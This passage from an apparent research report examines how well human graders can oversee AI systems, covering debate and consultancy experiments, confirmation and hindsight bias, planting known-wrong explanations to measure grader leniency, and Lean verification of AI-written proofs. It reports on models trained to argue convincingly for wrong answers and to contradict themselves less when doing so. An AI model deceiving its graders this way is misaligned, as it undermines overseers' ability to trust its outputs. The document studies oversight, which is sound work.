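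More surprisingly, calibration was worse when people saw both arguments. Recchia and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The score was 0.376 with both arguments and 0.329 without them. They explain that people without the arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right, so doubting it tended to worsen the score. On the simplest version of the score, if the model were right 75% of the time, someone who always gave its answer a 75% probability would score 0.19, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

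Rahman and colleagues found the opposite, with a better Brier score for debate (0.231) than for consultancy (0.335). The single adviser in their consultancy condition was wrong half the time, so trusting it was a bad policy. The two studies may also have scaled the score differently, so scores can safely be compared only within each study.

People who overruled a wrong answer often did so for good reasons. In 40 of the 72 cases, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer during the chat. But Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on models more consistent than GPT-3.5. Wen and colleagues' training had already made a model contradict itself less when it argued for wrong answers.

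The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, as accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it.

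Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. For example, two Lojban translations of a sentence about a funeral differed only in the word for crying, but the model's answer also explained the parts they shared. Confirming those parts could make the answer seem more trustworthy without showing which translation was better.

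Another explanation is that the questions that misled the model were also likely to mislead people who read about them online. Ten people researched the questions without ever seeing the model's answer, and they scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. But two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main study and two scored lower than nearly all of them, so the group is too small and varied to show whether this explanation is right.

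In *Confirmation Bias*, the published version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) call the first study preliminary. They say their results apply only to these simple methods and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The two arguments in the first study did not answer each other, so it didn't test a full debate.

### How people and a model can beat the model alone

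These results seem to conflict with an influential 2022 experiment, in which Samuel Bowman and others found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better on two tasks than either the model or people alone. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and the other used questions about stories that people didn't have time to read in full.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, people did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

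This strategy can work without any skill at judging explanations. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model gets 60% right whether or not the person knows them. If the person defers to the model on the rest, the pair will get 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 76% right. But the advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, as is roughly the case when someone grades a superhuman explanation.

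The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also can't explain the gains on the story questions, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

### A dispute over the comparison

Whether a method of oversight looks successful depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. If an adviser is right with probability p, a judge's accuracy is

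accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, H was about 0.82 and F about 0.63, very close to the rates in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies. The table applies the first study's rates to advisers of different quality.

| Share of the adviser's answers that are correct | Accuracy of the judge | Accuracy from accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
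| 75% | 71% | 75% |
| 98% | 81% | 98% |

The same judge raises accuracy by ten points in the top row and lowers it by seventeen in the bottom row, which uses GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the theoretical physics problems. With these rates, overruling the adviser improves accuracy only if the adviser is right less than about 68% of the time. Real judges would probably overrule an adviser less often if they knew it was nearly always right.

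Recchia and colleagues prefer to compare new methods with open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues don't provide such a test, because both told the lone adviser which answer to defend.

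Kenton and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, using AI models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage. Judges did better with debate when the model under test was wrong and worse when it was right. Recchia and colleagues found a similar gain with human judges when the model was wrong, but no matching loss when it was right.

Assigning wrong answers still gives researchers as many wrong answers as correct ones to study, and it shows what would happen if a system argued for something it could tell was false. A developer worried about deception may accept lower overall accuracy to catch more wrong answers. But Recchia and colleagues' comparison is better for deciding whether a method improves on trusting a good model.

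*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes replacing judge accuracy with a measure of how much more a method rewards a system for telling the truth than for deceiving. This measure makes sense when the verdicts will be used to train the system, but a doctor deciding whether to act on a diagnosis still needs to know how often the verdict is right.

Graders may also know or guess which answer the model favours before they hear a debate. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. For example, an evaluator who expects a capable model to be right about its own safety may give less weight to the side that disagrees with it. Most debate experiments avoid the problem by not telling judges which answer the model would have chosen.

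### When both arguments seem right

The model of the grader from the start of the report can show what happens when two arguments both seem obvious. Suppose that each argument gives an impression of rightness, that the two impressions are independent, and that the judge chooses the answer with the stronger one. The gap between the impressions then averages d' and has a standard deviation of √2, so the judge chooses correctly with probability

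accuracy = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of z and gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point.

The grader in the earlier table whose explanations made everything seem plausible had a sensitivity of 0.99. That grader accepted 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 67% if half the answers are correct. With an equally persuasive argument for each side, accuracy would rise to 76%, even if neither adviser mentioned the other's argument, because excess leniency would apply equally to both sides.

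This gain depends on correct arguments feeling at least somewhat better than wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one-sided explanations felt helpful for 84% of correct answers and 82% of wrong ones. Under the same assumptions, a judge who chose whichever of two such explanations felt more helpful would be right 52% of the time. Hearing both sides would correct the judge's overconfidence, but their accuracy would be barely better than chance.

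To do better, the judge needs the advisers to expose something that weakens the wrong argument, such as a quotation that isn't in the source, as with Guth's theorem, or a counterexample to a formula. If they disagree about a step the judge can't follow, a true objection and a false one may sound equally good. The experiments haven't established how much the replies add. Recchia and colleagues report that the strongest alternative to debate that Arnesen and others tested in 2024 was a pair of separate arguments, one for each answer, so having both arguments may provide much of the benefit.

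A grader who is unsure can pass the question to an expert, so doubt is useful if graders are unsure mostly when they would have been wrong. Carro and colleagues checked this by pooling judgments people made after reading debates. Overall, 61% of the judgments were correct. Of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but these were only 28% of the total. An evaluator who relied on them would have to pass nearly three quarters of the questions to an expert, and a quarter of the judgments they kept would still be wrong.

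## Whether graders can guard against the effect by committing first or checking independently

Some safeguards don't require a second adviser, whose argument the grader would also judge by how convincing it feels. A grader can write down an answer before reading the explanation, or try to explain how the opposite could be true. An evaluator can mix in explanations already known to be wrong and count how many the grader accepts. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

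### Writing down an answer before reading

A grader who first writes that a claim is "probably false" can't later say they expected it to be true. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt proposed in *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019) that researchers collect forecasts of a study's results before anyone knows them. If most forecasters expected the opposite, the finding wasn't obvious, even if it seems natural once published.

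Forecasts mainly protect against giving too little credit. The First Proof referee who thought an expert could solve the computability problem in a few hours could have made that estimate before seeing a solution. But a survey of mathematicians before OpenAI's disproof could only have shown that most of them believed Erdős's conjecture, not whether they would have found the counterexample if they had looked.

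An answer written in advance can also help a grader judge truth, if the grader knows something about the question. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the grader is right with probability g and the AI system with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

P(system right | they agree) = gp / (gp + (1 − g)(1 − p)).

The table uses a system that is right 75% of the time.

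| Grader's own accuracy | Chance the system is right when they agree | Chance the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 82% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 25% |

In the top row, the grader is guessing, as people often must with a superhuman explanation, so writing down the guess adds nothing. In the middle row, agreement is useful evidence, but a grader who disagrees should still side with the system. That may be hard for someone who has just committed to an answer, as it was for people who'd had an aha moment about a wrong explanation of a magic trick.

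*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they relied on an AI system's advice. One made them decide first and then let them revise, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only on request. With the three designs combined, people relied on wrong advice less than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Because this main comparison combined the designs, it doesn't isolate the effect of committing first. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition"). People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

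A language model can talk people out of a correct answer even after they have committed to it. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students answered every question beforehand, and many still gave up a correct answer they were very confident of. Because all of them answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

Making an estimate beforehand doesn't prevent hindsight bias either. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), 90 people read short scenarios with two possible outcomes. In one, researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical that could strengthen or weaken it. Participants estimated how likely each outcome was, learned what had happened, and then estimated again as if they didn't know. The average probability they gave the actual outcome rose from 50% to 63%, even though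 they had made their first estimate only moments before.

For another scenario, the same people learned the outcome first and estimated its likelihood at 59% on average. When they reread the scenario without the outcome, the average fell to 49%, about the same as for people who had never known it. This suggests people can sometimes set an outcome aside. However, the researchers had first explained hindsight bias and asked them to try not to use the outcome, so they may have lowered their estimates because they thought they were supposed to.

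When 64 of the participants returned two weeks later, their estimates depended mainly on the last answer they had given, not on knowing the outcome. A grader who revises an estimate after reading an explanation may therefore come to treat the revised figure as what they thought all along, so it is worth keeping the original.

### Explaining how the answer could be wrong

Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people see many possible causes and outcomes when they look ahead, but fix on one outcome and its causes when they look back. Asking people for another explanation is meant to counteract this. Roese and Vohs conclude that it can reduce hindsight bias, and Slovic and Fischhoff had partial success with it in 1977.

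Asking for too many reasons can backfire, as it did when Sanna and others asked people for ten thoughts, rather than two, about how the British–Gurkha war could have ended differently. Someone who has found six reasons and is stuck on the seventh has a stronger case than someone who stopped at two, but feels that they have run out of reasons.

The alternative also has to be easy to imagine. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Hirt and others in which people imagined a different winner of a basketball division. Among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, imagining that another strong team had won reduced bias more than imagining that a weak one had won. The benefit carried over to judgments about American football and the best sitcoms. A short exercise before a grading session might therefore help with later explanations too, at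 least for graders who enjoy effortful thinking.

Graders may struggle to think of even two alternatives to a superhuman explanation. A grader who can't think of any could take this as a sign that the AI system is right, in which case asking for alternatives would do harm. It may be better to ask which step would invalidate the conclusion if it were wrong, because a grader can often answer that without having an alternative.

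The exercise can also make graders doubt correct explanations. In the earlier example, the grader whose explanations made everything seem plausible accepted 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If thinking of alternatives removed this grader's excess leniency but left their sensitivity unchanged, they would accept 69% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones.

| Share of explanations that are correct | Accuracy before the exercise | Accuracy after it |
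|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 69% |
| 90% | 81% | 69% |

The exercise helps considerably with a system that is usually wrong and does harm with one that is usually right.

### Mixing in explanations that are known to be wrong

Evaluators can measure how easily graders accept wrong explanations by mixing some known to be wrong with the ones that need grading. Suppose two graders each judge 200 explanations from an AI system. The evaluator has included 40 known to be correct and 40 known to be wrong, without telling the graders which are which. Nobody knows how many of the other 120 are correct.

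| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted correct explanations accepted | 34 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Planted wrong explanations accepted | 12 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Other explanations accepted | 78 of 120 | 99 of 120 |

Grader B's acceptances make the system look much better, at 82.5% compared with 65%. But B also accepted 70% of the planted wrong explanations, while A accepted 30%. If a share s of the other explanations is correct, a grader with hit rate H and false acceptance rate F should accept a share

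a = sH + (1 − s)F, so s = (a − F) / (H − F).

For grader A, s = (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.64. For grader B, s = (0.825 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.63. Once the evaluator corrects for leniency, both graders' results imply that slightly under two thirds of the explanations are correct. But A's individual verdicts deserve more trust, since about 83% of the explanations that A accepted are correct, compared with 68% for B.

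These estimates are rough. With only 40 planted wrong explanations, the actual rate at which A accepts wrong explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%, which alone would put the share of correct explanations anywhere from 71% down to 51%. B's estimate is even less certain because it requires dividing by the small gap between 90% and 70%.

The method also assumes that graders treat planted explanations like the others. An evaluator can make a wrong proof by changing one line of a correct one, but the error may be easier to spot than those the system makes. If a model writes the planted explanations by deliberately defending wrong answers, they may be harder to spot than honest mistakes. When experts can verify only the easier explanations, planting those will make graders look better at judging hard ones than they are.

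Reversed explanations, like those Wong and Townsend used, avoid the last problem because nobody needs to know the right answer. Suppose half the graders read an explanation of why a claim is true, and 80% accept it, while the other half read an explanation of why it is false, and 65% accept that. The two conclusions can't both be right, so at least 65% of one group accepted a false conclusion. The graders' sensitivity is at most z(0.80) − z(0.65) = 0.46, and it is −0.46 if the less popular conclusion is true. An evaluator could do this with a question that no person can answer, though the result may not apply to a system's honest mistakes.

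### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved, regardless of how the step reads. The solution that cited a theorem missing from Larry Guth's paper would have failed, because Lean would have required a proof of that theorem. The checker also doesn't accept an appeal to "standard arguments" in place of a hard step.

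In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately used AI models to prove VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, and published versions of their proofs in Lean. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of larger tables, and the conjecture is that none exists for the permanent.

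*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes both results as lower bounds on the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table with n rows. Anthropic's proof shows that this number grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A method counts as fast if it needs at most about n^k operations for some fixed k. Since n^k = exp(k log n), and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every k, no fast method for computing the permanent exists.

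Few people could judge such a proof by reading it. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's proof has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean checks those lines, but this doesn't confirm that the final theorem is the one the paper describes.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by a mathematician who works with Lean, shows how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right, but it is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could complete a proof of it, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous because its proof can pass the check.

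This happened with quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's models proved that a pure form of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and five physicists examined the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed. They consider this the hard part of the review, since a computer settles whether the proof is valid.

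In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that the check covered the whole result.

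Felt obviousness can still mislead someone comparing the formal statement with the English one, because two statements can seem to match when they don't. Asking a model to compare them doesn't remove the problem if that model makes the same mistakes as the one that wrote them. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes an Anthropic paper on another computer science problem as reporting that AI models compared the paper's printed and formal proofs.

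The comparison is still much less work than checking the proof. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement draws on files with more than 250,000 lines, but the important definitions take up only about 5,600. Xena also points out that the strongest evidence that the statement is accurate is that it has been proved. A slip in one of the definitions would probably have made the theorem false, as in the Fermat example. This reasoning works best for theorems that are exact and hard to satisfy by accident, and it gives little protection against a statement that is too weak.

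### Correct proofs that are hard to understand

A computer can check a proof that no person understands. OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the written paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She complained that the paper mentioned earlier work without explaining why it applied, and that the citations were often irrelevant.

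Readers could also make the opposite mistake and judge a written account too kindly because they know that the theorem is true. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the Yang–Mills reviewers planned to release the Lean proof first and 1,147 pages of prose later, so readers of the prose would already know that the theorem was true. If hindsight bias works as it did in Fischhoff's experiments, that knowledge could make a muddled argument seem to lead naturally to its conclusion. Checking the theorem doesn't prevent this, so graders need to judge the explanation separately. A test such as explaining it back would show whether they had followed it.

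*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal that also distinguishes a correct answer from understanding. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

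The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. They say that companies now often announce solutions in a rush, without properly describing the methods or the earlier work behind them. If so, a correct solution is no longer a good sign that anyone has understood something new, and graders can infer little about the explanation from a high mark for correctness.

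Understanding also affects what people can do with a result. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't simply ask mathematicians for the answers they need, because without the relevant understanding they can't work out what to ask.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks their objections will seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he notes that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in a similar way. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one person must understand an entire proof, but it doesn't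 answer the complaint about rushed announcements, because interpreting a proof takes time and requires people willing to do it.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of an October summit of 32 mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice and that subject experts guide the libraries of definitions such proofs rely on.

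### Subjects without a proof checker

Formal proof works only for claims that follow from precise definitions and axioms. Even in physics it covers only the mathematics, so the Yang–Mills proof shows that a theory exists, but only experiments can show whether nature behaves as the theory predicts. Lean could confirm that a diagnosis follows from a list of assumptions, but not that the patient has the disease. Most explanations in medicine, economics, history and law depend on observations or on judgments about people.

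Graders in these subjects can check only parts of an explanation. They can look up a quotation, repeat a calculation, run a program or try to replicate an experiment. A wrong answer can still pass these checks, as many wrong programs did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

Some explanations never get a decisive test. Nobody can rerun the British–Gurkha war to find out whether caution among British officers decided it. Reversed explanations could still show that graders' verdicts on the question are unreliable, but they couldn't show why the British won.
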